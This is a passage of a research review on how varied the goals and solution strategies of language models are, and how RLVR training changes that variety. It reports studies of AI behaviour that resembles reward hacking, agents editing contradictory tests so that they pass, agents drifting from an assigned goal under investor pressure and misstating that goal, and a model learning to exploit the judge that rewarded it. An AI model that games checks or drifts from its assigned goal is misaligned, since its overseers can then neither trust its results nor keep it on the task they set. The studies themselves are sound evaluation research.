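The collapse onto one reading is therefore good evidence of low diversity in interpretation. It is much weaker evidence about broader goals, because a model could read an instruction the same way every time and still vary in whether it aims to satisfy the user or the checker.

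### Free choice among six goals

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) removes the assigned goal. Its game has six potions, each requiring two or four ingredients in a fixed order that the player isn't told. On every turn the player chooses a potion, guesses the recipe and learns whether it worked. After 144 free choices, a surprise test covers all six potions.

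The researchers compared 175 people with 50 runs from each of five models, including Centaur, a model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. They calculated the entropy of each player's choices, which has a maximum of ln 6, or 1.79 nats. These are the averages, with the corresponding effective number of goals:

| Player | Goal entropy | Effective number of goals | Same goal as on previous turn | Correct recipes during free choice | Correct recipes in test on the six potions |
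|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.67 | 5.3 | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 | 4.5 | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| Centaur | 1.41 | 4.1 | 35% | 26% | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | 1.2 | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 1.1 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 1.1 | 93% | 7% | 16% |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe and repeated it, so it succeeded often during free choice but did little better in the test than a player who knows one of the six recipes.

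These entropies measure variety within a run, but the diversity of a sample set depends on differences between runs. A model that never changes its goal during a run could still choose a different goal in each new run. Molinaro and colleagues conclude that runs of the same model vary little, though the amount of variation depends on how one describes the goals.

Claude's favourite was the first potion on the list in all 50 runs. The order and the recipes differed between ten versions of the game, so this habit probably led to different potions. Within a run, Claude tended to choose either almost only two-ingredient potions or almost none, with an average of 62% and a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. GPT-5's favourite position varied, but 93% of its choices were two-ingredient potions. Claude therefore looks more uniform than GPT-5 when measured by list position, but less uniform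 when measured by difficulty. Comparing only runs of the same version would remove some of this ambiguity, but each model had only about five runs per version.

Temperature and prompting also affected the results. When Molinaro and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1, the setting in the main experiment, to 0, Centaur's entropy fell from 1.41 to 0.01, so nearly all of its variety had come from random sampling. Gemini's fell only to 1.30. Prompting the models to reason step by step raised Gemini's entropy to 1.70 and Qwen's to 0.73, but lowered GPT-5's to 0.04. Telling them to act as human participants made little difference to GPT-5 or Qwen.

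A potion may not be the player's goal in every run. A player may choose one only because it reliably brings a message of success, in which case the potion is a means to that message and brewing it repeatedly is an efficient strategy. Molinaro and colleagues compare this behaviour to reward hacking, which means exploiting a reward in an unintended way, although the game offered no prize for success. Another player may try every potion to learn all the recipes. A further experiment could stop giving feedback on a potion once the player has brewed it. If GPT-5 then moved to another potion, that would suggest its goal had been the success message.

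### Agents without a task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, went further and gave agents no list of goals to choose from. The prompt told them that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each agent ran for ten cycles, with a memory that lasted from one cycle to the next and a tool for sending messages to a human operator. Szeider ran six models three times each and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

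| Model | Carried out a project | Ran experiments on itself | Developed theories about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Szeider describes the consistent models as deterministic, but three runs can't establish that. By the same calculation as for the programs, three matching runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of up to about 63% that the next run will show another pattern. The differences between models are more convincing. All six runs of the two OpenAI models were projects, compared with one of the other twelve runs.

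The temperatures were between 0 and 0.2, which probably made each model's runs more alike than they would be in ordinary use. But Grok showed all three patterns at a temperature of 0, so something other than temperature must have made its runs differ. The operator's replies are one possible cause. In one Claude Opus run, the agent turned from philosophical analogies to scientific theories after the operator challenged a connection it had drawn to a mathematical theorem.

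The prompt also favoured some activities over others, because it described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. The patterns are very broad. In one run, o3 designed an algorithm inspired by ant colonies, and in another, GPT-5 built a system for organising knowledge. Both count as projects, although their intended outcomes differ. If each topic counted as a goal, the same runs would look much more diverse.

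Szeider also didn't test whether the agents would persist with their activities if something got in the way. The experiment therefore shows which activities the agents took up under this prompt, but not how firmly they pursued them.

### Stated goals and actions

Asking a model what its goal is would be much easier than inferring the goal from its behaviour. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) compared models' stated goals with their behaviour in a simulated investment fund. They told an agent either to minimise the emissions of the companies in its portfolio or to maximise profit. Each available stock suited only one of these goals, so buying stocks for one goal meant neglecting the other.

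The researchers then applied pressure towards the other goal, for example with emails from dissatisfied investors. The drift score is how much the share of the agent's budget spent on the right stocks falls under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. When the agent was simply told its goal, the four models' scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for a goal of low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit. Telling the agent to pursue only its assigned goal reduced drift considerably.

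In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue profit for a while as a step towards its main goal, then return to reducing emissions. The researchers measured what it bought after the switch and whether it sold the stocks it no longer needed. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought the right stocks but increasingly failed to sell the old ones as the profit phase grew longer. A single goal label for the run would be misleading, because the model bought stocks that fit the emissions goal while still holding stocks that fit the profit goal.

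At the end of each run that combined the switch with pressure, the researchers asked the agent to state its goal, and an LLM judge compared the answer with the assigned goal. Models that drifted more also stated a wrong or mixed goal more often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never drifted and always stated the assigned goal, while GPT-4o mini drifted the most and stated a wrong or mixed goal in a large majority of its runs.

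This agreement is encouraging, but it is between averages for only four models, so it doesn't show that a stated goal is accurate for a particular run. The models also answered after acting, with the whole history still in context, so a model could give a matching answer by describing what it had just done, even if no such goal had guided its choices. Asking for the goal before the decisive choice would be a stronger test, although the question might influence the choice.

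Drift may come from imitation rather than a new goal. Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's messages from the profit phase with random strings, which removed every example of pursuing profit. Drift still increased with the number of these messages, apparently because the agents imitated their earlier outputs. Most of the correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant, so the researchers call this evidence suggestive. If imitation is the cause, an agent that keeps buying profitable stocks may only be continuing a pattern. Similarly, in an experiment with two contradictory tests, an agent that edits both might be imitating its earlier outputs rather than pursuing a stable goal.

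### Reaching a state without pursuing it

Goal-level diversity is separate from goal-directedness, the extent to which an agent's behaviour serves a particular goal. An agent can reach the same end state in every run without pursuing it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse in a maze where every path leads to a black hole. The mouse always ends up there, but so would one that moved at random. Similarly, if a faulty test program reports success whatever the code does, every run of the leap-year agent ends with a passing test. The agent's goal can't be inferred from these outcomes, even though they have zero entropy.

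A measure of goal-directedness therefore needs a comparison with undirected behaviour. It should also allow for ability, because an agent can pursue a goal and fail. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, include both:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within the model's ability − random result)

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks but can only measure the blocks inaccurately, so repeating the measurements gives a better estimate. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers it would build if its estimates were equally accurate during the larger task. If random towers average 15 cm, the model's towers 16 cm and the simulated ones 17 cm, the model's goal-directedness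 is 1/2.

Every model measured each block fewer times when the measurements were part of a larger task, and most scored clearly below 1 on the tower task. Encouragement in the prompt helped only partly. In another task, where the models planned and built two towers of similar height, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes but still scored very high, because they did about as well as their abilities allowed.

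The score covers only the goal in the prompt, but a model may also be pursuing other goals. For example, a model that has learned to keep its work short may stop measuring early. An average score can also hide goal-level diversity. If a model fully pursues the stated goal in half of its runs and acts randomly in the rest, its average is 0.5, the same as if it achieved half of the possible improvement every time. Scores for individual runs would show the difference if chance has only a small effect on each result.

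Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in the potion game shows why both properties matter. It always favoured the first potion on the list, but its recipes were correct only 7% of the time. Guessing would succeed about 8% of the time for two-ingredient potions and 4% for the others, so there was little sign that the model pursued its goal effectively. Lack of ability can't fully explain this, because its success rate rose to 45% in a game with the same structure but acrobatic moves instead of potions.

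### Distractions and mistaken beliefs

Arghal and colleagues tested goal-directedness by having GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate to a target square on a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the target in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the target in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17%, and 75% of its unnecessary moves were towards the key. When there were two equally short routes and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

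An observer who looked only at successful arrivals would conclude that every run had the same goal. The agent's attraction to the useless key shows that something else also influenced it, but this isn't necessarily a second goal. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may associate keys with progress in games. A stronger test would make the key progressively harder to reach and check whether the agent still went after it.

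An agent may also take a wrong turn because it is mistaken about where things are. To test for this, the researchers trained a small neural network to reconstruct the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed grid, as one would expect from an agent that pursues the target with imperfect information.

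This evidence is weaker than the percentage makes it seem. Often two of the four possible moves lead towards the target, so even an incorrect map will make some wrong moves look right by chance. Averaged over grid sizes, the agent's moves also fit the real grid better than they fit the reconstructed map (86.9% against 82.5%). The agent's choices changed only when the researchers altered the network's internal activity at all layers at once, not when they altered a single layer, so the experiments haven't yet established that the map guides the moves.

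### The objection that goals depend on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They mainly criticise a definition by MacDermott and colleagues (2024), under which a system is goal-directed to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by assuming it is optimising a particular goal. The result depends on which goals the observer considers and how the observer models the environment. For example, a mouse that heads for cheese in a maze may be after that piece of cheese, any cheese or any food. All three descriptions predict the same path until someone changes what is in the maze, and the observer could always consider a more detailed one.

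Looking inside the system may not solve this problem. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that this is because very different weights can serve the same goal. Their result shows that a goal may have no single recognisable form inside a network, but it doesn't rule out the approach of Arghal and colleagues, who read a model's activity during a task rather than its weights.

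The objection is strong against any claim to have found a model's one true goal, but less damaging to a comparison between stated alternatives. An observer can determine whether, and how often, the leap-year agent edits a test that contradicts the specification, even though they can't settle every question about its goals. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that such measures can be useful if researchers make their assumptions explicit.

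The most important assumption in measuring goal-level diversity is the list of candidate goals. Suppose a model edits contradictory tests in half of the runs and reports the conflict in the other half. If the candidates are working code and a passing test, the model appears to pursue two goals. If the list also includes doing what the user most probably wants, that goal alone could explain all the runs, provided the model interprets the instruction differently across them. A new experiment could test this explanation by telling the model what the user wants and checking whether the difference disappears.

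## Training experiments that track more than one level

Several groups have measured variety in both wording and strategy before and after training. Strategy variety fell in some experiments and rose in others. Much of this apparent conflict arises because the groups counted different things and used different models for comparison.

### Strategy coverage before and after RLVR

Lee and colleagues took two models that had only been pretrained, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, and trained them on competition problems. They trained one version of each with GRPO, which rewards only correct answers, and other versions with DQO or DIVER, which also reward variety. DQO rewards groups of solutions whose embeddings are far apart. DIVER gives correct solutions a bonus either for sharing few phrases with the other solutions or for containing equations that the others lack.

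After 100 training steps, the researchers measured accuracy on OlympiadBench and counted strategies on 150 easier problems that allow several approaches:

| Training | 3B: pass@1 | 3B: pass@32 | 3B: cov@16 | 7B: pass@1 | 7B: pass@32 | 7B: cov@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.302 | 19.1% | 66.5% | 1.956 |
| GRPO | 27.8% | 64.4% | 1.786 | 37.1% | 71.7% | 1.761 |
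| DQO | 26.5% | 63.9% | 1.853 | 31.9% | 66.2% | 1.508 |
| DIVER, phrases | 28.2% | 65.9% | 1.519 | 38.4% | 72.2% | 1.524 |
| DIVER, equations | 29.3% | 66.7% | 1.884 | 39.4% | 71.1% | 1.573 |

GRPO nearly doubled single-attempt accuracy, but the expected number of strategies in 16 correct solutions fell by 22% for the 3B model and 10% for the 7B model. These percentages understate the loss because any set of correct solutions contains at least one strategy. The expected number of strategies beyond the first fell by 40% and 20%, respectively. Even so, pass@32 rose in every case but one, so the models still solved more of the harder problems in 32 attempts.

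Lee and colleagues trained the 3B model with each method on three random seeds. GRPO averaged 1.71 strategies and the other methods between 1.61 and 1.75, with standard deviations of 0.09 to 0.14. All were clearly below the base model's 2.30, but the data don't show that any variety reward preserved more strategies than GRPO. The 7B result is less certain because its fall of 0.195 is only about twice the standard deviation of GRPO's 3B runs. After 200 steps, the 3B model's coverage had fallen to 1.45 with both GRPO and the phrase version of DIVER. DQO kept 1.59, but its accuracy did not improve over the additional 100 steps.

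The fall in coverage could overstate the loss of good methods. The researchers checked only final answers, so training may have removed some faulty arguments that happened to end in the right number.

### Variety within one method

Both versions of DIVER kept their own diversity scores up during training while coverage fell. To find out where the variety came from, Lee and colleagues divided the phrase score into distances between solutions that share a method and distances between solutions that don't:

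score = a × w + (1 − a) × b

Here a is the share of solution pairs that use the same method, w is the average distance between solutions in those pairs, and b is the average distance between solutions that use different methods. The score can rise because w or b rises, or because a changes. Between steps 25 and 100, 80.6% of the increase came from w.

The 80.6% may mostly reflect how common same-method pairs were. If 80% of pairs share a method and training increases every distance by 0.05, the score rises by 0.05. Same-method pairs then account for 80% of the increase, even though the distances within different-method pairs grew just as much.

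The analysis of equations avoids this problem by holding the mix of methods constant. The researchers scored sets of four solutions that either all used one method or were split evenly between two. Equation diversity rose sharply in the one-method sets and stayed about the same in the mixed ones. The model had learned from the bonus to write the same method with different equations.

### Rewordings and different next steps

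In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) looked at the individual steps of solutions, whereas a strategy count treats each solution as a whole. They collected about 20,000 correct solutions to 235 AIME problems from four strong models and had a language model split each solution into steps. An LLM judge then merged equivalent steps, which turned the solutions to each problem into a tree. The tree branches where several solutions share a beginning but continue with different steps.

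At each branching point, one can ask how strongly a model prefers one continuation to another. Candidate preference entropy (CPE) starts from s, the average log-probability per token that the model gives each continuation, and turns the two averages into shares:

P₁ = exp(s₁) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)]

CPE = −P₁ ln P₁ − P₂ ln P₂

If the averages are −0.5 and −1.0, the shares are 0.62 and 0.38, and the CPE is 0.66. If training lowers the second average to −1.5, the shares become 0.73 and 0.27, and the CPE falls to 0.58. The CPE reaches its maximum of 0.69 when the model has no preference.

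Saha and colleagues used this to compare two kinds of choice after the same beginning. The first is between a step and a rewording of it, and the second is between that step and a different next step. They compared these in four model families, each with a version trained by RLVR and a distilled version, which had learned to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning.

The RLVR models had lower CPE between different next steps in all four families. CPE between rewordings also fell, though not significantly for Qwen3.5-9B. CPE fell more between different steps than between rewordings in three families, while the difference was not significant for Qwen3-8B (p = 0.11). A stronger preference for particular phrasings therefore can't explain the whole change.

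The shifts were small but very consistent. In a larger set of 10,000 comparisons per family, the average fall in CPE between different steps ranged from 0.006 to 0.035, and CPE fell in at least 95% of comparisons in every family. CPE also makes preferences look much weaker than they are, because it averages log-probabilities over tokens. The researchers used the first 20 tokens of each continuation. Over that length, a log-probability difference of 0.5 per token makes one continuation about 22,000 times as probable as the other, but CPE represents this as a 62–38 choice. Adding the log-probabilities instead did not change the conclusions.

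Other models had written these candidate steps, so the test doesn't show what the trained models would write themselves. For two families, Saha and colleagues therefore sampled 128 continuations from each model at 200 shared beginnings and had the judge group them by meaning. These are the changes from the distilled model to the same model after RLVR:

| Measure | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
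| Share of continuations in the largest group | +3.3 points | +7.0 points |
| Entropy over groups | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| Number of groups | −2.25 | −7.97 |

If the entropies are in nats, the effective number of next steps fell by about 16% and 35%. Some of the missing steps may have been mistakes, because this test did not filter out continuations that led to wrong answers. The CPE test doesn't have this weakness, because all its candidates came from correct solutions.

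However, two solutions can take different next steps and still use the same strategy. If they calculate the same quantities in a different order, they fall on different branches of the tree, although their methods may be identical. The BODHI results therefore show that the models lost diversity in more than wording, but not how many complete strategies they lost.

### Narrower routes and better recovery in mazes

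Maze solutions don't vary in wording, because every output is a sequence built from the same four possible moves. Saha and colleagues trained two models on correct maze solutions and then applied RLVR. Over 1,000 runs on each of 50 mazes, the entropy of the squares a model visited fell from 2.34 to 1.81 for Qwen3-8B, and from 1.93 to 1.61 for SmolLM3-3B.

This could simply mean that the models walked into fewer walls. In corridors, where only one way leads on, the RLVR models were indeed less uncertain about the next move, as they should be. To find out whether RLVR also narrowed the choice among legal moves, the researchers interfered with the moves of Qwen3-8B in 500 mazes:

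| Condition | Solved before RLVR | Solved after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.6% | 13.0% |
| Illegal moves blocked | 62.6% | 39.2% |
| One move on the shortest path blocked | 3.8% | 4.6% |

When illegal moves were blocked, the version without RLVR solved far more mazes than the RLVR model. If RLVR had taught the model only to avoid walls, the two versions should have solved about the same number, so the researchers conclude that RLVR had also made some legal routes less likely. They also cite the last row, where blocking a move on the shortest path reduced the RLVR model's successes by 65% and the other version's by only 50%. That comparison is weak, since the RLVR model had more successes to lose and the two final rates differ by less than the margin of error of either.

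The models corrected themselves more often even as their variety fell. At 2,500 dead ends, the average probability of turning back rose from 0.7% to 15.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 6.5% to 16.9% for SmolLM3-3B. In mathematics, the researchers inserted an irrelevant step from another problem into a partial solution and checked whether the model still reached the right answer. All four RLVR models did so more often than their distilled counterparts. Higher overall accuracy could explain part of this difference, but the published figures for Gemma-3-12B make it possible to correct for that. Among the problems this model solved without the inserted step, the share it still solved with the step rose from 38% before RLVR to 50% after.

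A model can therefore explore fewer solution paths and still be better at abandoning a bad one. Saha and colleagues suggest that RLVR raises single-attempt accuracy without new strategies because the model makes fewer invalid moves and recovers from them more often.

### Variety among usable outputs

Some evidence suggests the opposite. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that variety is useful only among outputs that are good enough to use. They compared preference tuning, which trains a model towards outputs that people or a reward model prefer, with supervised fine-tuning on example answers.

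The 108 programming prompts describe only the format of the input, such as a list of groups of four numbers, and let the model choose what to compute. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program is valid if it runs on every test input and returns something, and two valid programs count as the same if all their outputs match. The basic score is the number of different valid behaviours divided by 32.

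Suppose a model writes eight valid programs before tuning, all with different behaviour, and 24 afterwards with 12 behaviours among them. The score rises from 0.25 to 0.375, so a user who wants many working programs is better off. But any two valid programs are now more likely to do the same thing. The study found this pattern. The table gives the change from supervised fine-tuning to preference tuning in standard deviations (Cohen's d):

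| What varies | All programs | Valid programs only |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | +0.77 | −1.31 |
| Syntax trees | −1.30 | −0.32, not significant |
| Word sequences | −0.83 | −0.05, not significant |
| Embeddings | −1.86 | −1.39 |

Over all programs, form became less varied and usable behaviour more varied. Among valid programs alone, words and syntax changed little and behaviour became less varied. Shypula and colleagues attribute the overall gain in the variety of usable behaviour to a larger number of good outputs rather than to more variety among them.

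The gain for programs may also be partly an artefact of the scoring. For these comparisons, the researchers used a pairwise version of the score, which counts a valid program and a failed one as different. A model whose 32 programs all work and do the same thing scores 0, whereas one with 16 identical working programs and 16 failures scores 256/496, or 0.52. A model that starts with few valid programs can therefore raise its score by writing more working copies of one program.

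The score for creative writing doesn't have this flaw, because it multiplies the difference between two stories by the quality of both. Preference tuning raised that score too, by 1.54 standard deviations, while the unweighted difference in theme fell by 2.39. Word variety rose in the stories, unlike in the programs. An LLM judge rated both the quality and the similarity of the stories, so errors in either rating could affect the result.

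### Training methods that widened variety

Four groups report that a suitable training method can prevent or even reverse the loss. The strongest evidence comes from Yeo and colleagues, whose method, EAPO, needs no diversity judge. GRPO assigns equal credit or blame to every token of a solution. When a solution succeeds, EAPO gives up to four times as much credit to tokens where the model was uncertain. When a solution fails, it gives up to four times as much blame to tokens where the model was confident. The aim is to make lucky discoveries repeatable and to stop the model from repeating mistakes.

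With Qwen3-4B-Base, average accuracy over six sets of problems was 31.0% for EAPO and 24.5% for GRPO. EAPO also found 62.2% of the known successful strategies in 32 attempts, compared with 51.6% for GRPO, but this measure favors more accurate models. The researchers therefore collected 32 correct solutions per problem from every version of the model, which was possible for 27 of 123 problems. The base model used an average of 1.86 strategies, GRPO 1.74 and EAPO 2.42. Four other methods averaged between 1.85 and 2.10. Judging by the spread between Lee and colleagues' repeated runs, differences of about 0.1 could easily be noise, but EAPO's lead is much larger.

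Hu and colleagues use an LLM judge to reward rare strategies. The judge groups eight attempts at a problem by strategy, and training divides the credit for each attempt by the size of its group, or by a power of that size. A correct solution keeps its full credit if no other attempt uses its strategy. The same rule applies to wrong attempts, so training penalizes a failure less when its strategy is common.

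Qwen2.5-7B's pass@k on AIME, averaged over all numbers of attempts from 1 to 256, was 0.335 after training with this method, 0.302 before RLVR and 0.273 after ordinary RLVR. On the mathematics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the method only matched the original model, at 0.291. On the 20 AIME problems with lists of published methods, the trained model covered more methods than the original on four and tied on the other 16. On one of the four, the geometry problem, coverage rose from two of five methods to all five. If the two models had been equally likely to lead on each of the four, the trained model would have led on all four one time in 16. Each model had 32 attempts rather than 32 correct solutions, so the trained model's higher accuracy may also have increased its coverage.

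Orney and colleagues reward whole sets of solutions with a method called Poly-EPO. A set's score is the share of its solutions that are correct, multiplied by the ratio of strategies to solutions. Four correct solutions that all use one strategy score 1 × 1/4, or 0.25, the same as four solutions that use two strategies but include only two correct answers (1/2 × 2/4). Because all members of a set share its score, a failed attempt at a new strategy can still earn credit.

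As a 4B model was trained with Poly-EPO, the number of strategies among its correct solutions rose steadily. With GRPO, the number began to fall after about 200 steps, and with GRPO plus a separate bonus for unusual solutions, it stayed roughly flat. Pass@k also grew most with Poly-EPO as the number of attempts increased. On some tests, the original model overtook both GRPO versions from as few as 32 attempts. The Poly-EPO model's outputs also diverged from one another earlier in the text, although this could be a difference in wording.

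Li and colleagues studied open-ended requests, such as recommending a shop, with a method called DARLING. It multiplies a reward for quality by the share of other responses that differ in meaning. This is preference training rather than RLVR, but it shows clearly how two levels can move apart:

| Llama model and training | Number of different meanings | Share of four-word sequences that are different |
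|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 5.28 | 93.9% |
| 8B, GRPO | 2.08 | 92.8% |
| 8B, DARLING | 5.49 | 96.0% |
| 70B, original | 2.95 | 91.7% |
| 70B, GRPO | 2.31 | 94.6% |
| 70B, DARLING | 4.26 | 95.3% |

GRPO eliminated more than half of the 8B model's distinct meanings but barely changed its word score. For the 70B model, the word score rose while the number of meanings fell. On competition mathematics, DARLING achieved higher pass@1 and pass@k than GRPO. However, Li and colleagues used pass@k as the measure of variety in that test and did not count strategies.

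### When the reward comes from a judge

Lee and colleagues also tried to reward strategies directly, but failed. During training, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B grouped the correct solutions to each problem by strategy, and a solution in a group of n earned a bonus of 1/n, 1/√n or a smoothed version of 1/√n. For eight correct solutions, bonuses of 1/n add up to 1 if the judge puts them all in one group, but 8 if it puts each in its own group, whether or not the strategies differ.

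After training, the researchers counted strategies with this judge and with GPT-5.2, which had played no part in training:

| Training of the 3B model | cov@16, judge used in training | cov@16, independent judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.031 | 2.302 |
| GRPO | 1.702 | 1.786 |
| Bonus of 1/√n | 1.657 | 1.426 |
| Smoothed bonus | 1.786 | 1.499 |
| Bonus of 1/n | 1.708 | 1.492 |

The independent judge counted more strategies than the training judge for the models that had never received the bonus, and fewer for all three that had. With the 1/√n bonus, the training judge's count fell by 18% from the base model and the independent judge's by 38%. The independent judge's count dropped below the training judge's within the first few steps. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to write solutions that only the training judge counted as different.

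By the training judge's count, every bonus left the model with fewer strategies than the base model, and the best result exceeded GRPO's by only 0.08. The reward therefore achieved little even by its own measure. An independent judge found fewer strategies than after ordinary RLVR, which suggests that the smoothed bonus made the loss of strategies worse. Researchers who used only the training judge could have concluded that the bonus slightly slowed this loss.

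### Why the results differ

The studies used different comparisons, which the next table sets side by side. "Equal numbers" means that the researchers compared the same number of correct or valid outputs, or used a measure that doesn't depend on that number:

| Study | Starting or comparison model | Equal numbers | Who or what counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, GRPO and surface rewards | Base | Yes | Independent judge | Fewer strategies |
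| Lee and colleagues, judge reward | Base | Yes | Training judge and independent judge | Fewer strategies for both |
| Saha and colleagues | Distilled | No | Independent judge | Fewer next steps |
| Shypula and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning | Both ways | Program outputs | More usable behaviours overall, less variety among valid programs |
| Yeo and colleagues, EAPO | Base | Yes | Independent judge | More strategies |
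| Hu and colleagues | Instruction-tuned | No | People | More on 4 of 20 problems |
| Orney and colleagues, Poly-EPO | Base | No | Training judge | More strategies |
| Li and colleagues, DARLING | Instruction-tuned | No | Classifier trained on the same labels as the reward | More meanings |

Most of the apparent conflict between Shypula and colleagues and the studies that found a loss comes from whether all outputs are counted or only good ones. Shypula and colleagues also found a loss when they counted only valid programs. This difference in counting can't explain EAPO's lead, which held under both methods. It may explain part of Poly-EPO's rise, since a model that solves more problems produces more correct solutions in which a judge can find strategies. GRPO's later fall in that study is convincing because accuracy normally rises during training, which should have increased the count.

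A gain over GRPO is a weaker result than a gain over the model before training. With the 8B model, DARLING ended only 0.21 above the original, so most of its advantage over GRPO came from avoiding GRPO's loss of diversity. EAPO exceeded both its base model and GRPO. The BODHI comparison doesn't show how far RLVR moves a model from its base, because distillation had already changed the model. In two of the four families, the RLVR version was trained directly from the base model rather than the distilled one, so the differences in those families could come from distillation as well as RLVR.

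Problem selection probably affects how many strategies a model loses in training more than whether it loses any. Lee and colleagues chose problems with at least three workable approaches, so their models had strategies to lose. Yeo and colleagues did not require multiple approaches, and their base model used only 1.86 strategies even in 32 correct solutions. That may be why GRPO lowered their count by only 0.12, compared with 0.52 for Lee and colleagues' 3B model. The drop may also have been smaller because Yeo and colleagues trained less, using 16 problems per step compared with Lee and colleagues' 128. Neither count covers the hardest problems.

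Orney and colleagues define strategy more finely, counting differences at key steps, so Poly-EPO might have increased these differences without producing a plan that Lee and colleagues' judge would count as new. But ordinary RLVR reduced variety under both definitions, and BODHI found a reduction in single steps. How finely strategy is defined could therefore explain some of the gains but not the losses.

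Model size explains these results less well. Lee and colleagues found a smaller loss in the larger model, but that model started with fewer strategies and ended with almost the same number as the smaller one. BODHI found narrowing in models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and the reported gains come from an overlapping range of 4 to 70 billion. The failure of the judge reward is known only for a 3-billion-parameter model, so a larger one might respond differently.

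The most serious doubt about the gains arises when the judge that counted them also supplied the reward, as in Orney and colleagues' experiment. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the reward and the count came from two classifiers trained on the same human labels. Lee and colleagues showed that such a count can hide a loss. Poly-EPO improved pass@k, which doesn't depend on a judge, so its benefit to accuracy is real, but this doesn't prove that the additional groups were different strategies. The gains from EAPO and from Hu and colleagues' method were not counted by the judge that supplied the reward, although the human count covered only 20 problems.

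It may also matter whether the reward adds diversity to quality or multiplies the two. Lee and colleagues added a diversity bonus to the reward for correctness, and it did not increase the number of strategies. Orney and colleagues also added a bonus, and the number of strategies did not increase even according to the judge that supplied the bonus. The methods that report gains with a judge or classifier all multiply quality by diversity. A direct test would train the same model separately with each kind of reward, then use an independent judge to count strategies among equal numbers of correct solutions.

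### What these experiments leave out about goals

None of these studies measured goal-level diversity. When a fixed checker grades a math answer, a run aimed at solving the problem and one aimed at satisfying the checker usually earn the same reward for the same text. In the mazes, the researchers set the destination and varied only the routes.

Shypula and colleagues' programming prompts come closer to revealing a goal, because the model chooses what to compute. But a program's behaviour shows the outcome it reached, which may differ from the one the model intended. Similarly, a model that recommends different shops could have the single goal of being helpful. The judge experiment doesn't reveal a goal either, because training makes any text that earns a bonus more likely. Solutions that only one judge considers different can therefore become common even if the model isn't trying to mislead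 that judge.

To track goals through training, researchers would have to test the model before and after RLVR on tasks where the checker accepts a wrong result, such as those with Zhong and colleagues' contradictory tests. They would then compare how often each version exploits the error.
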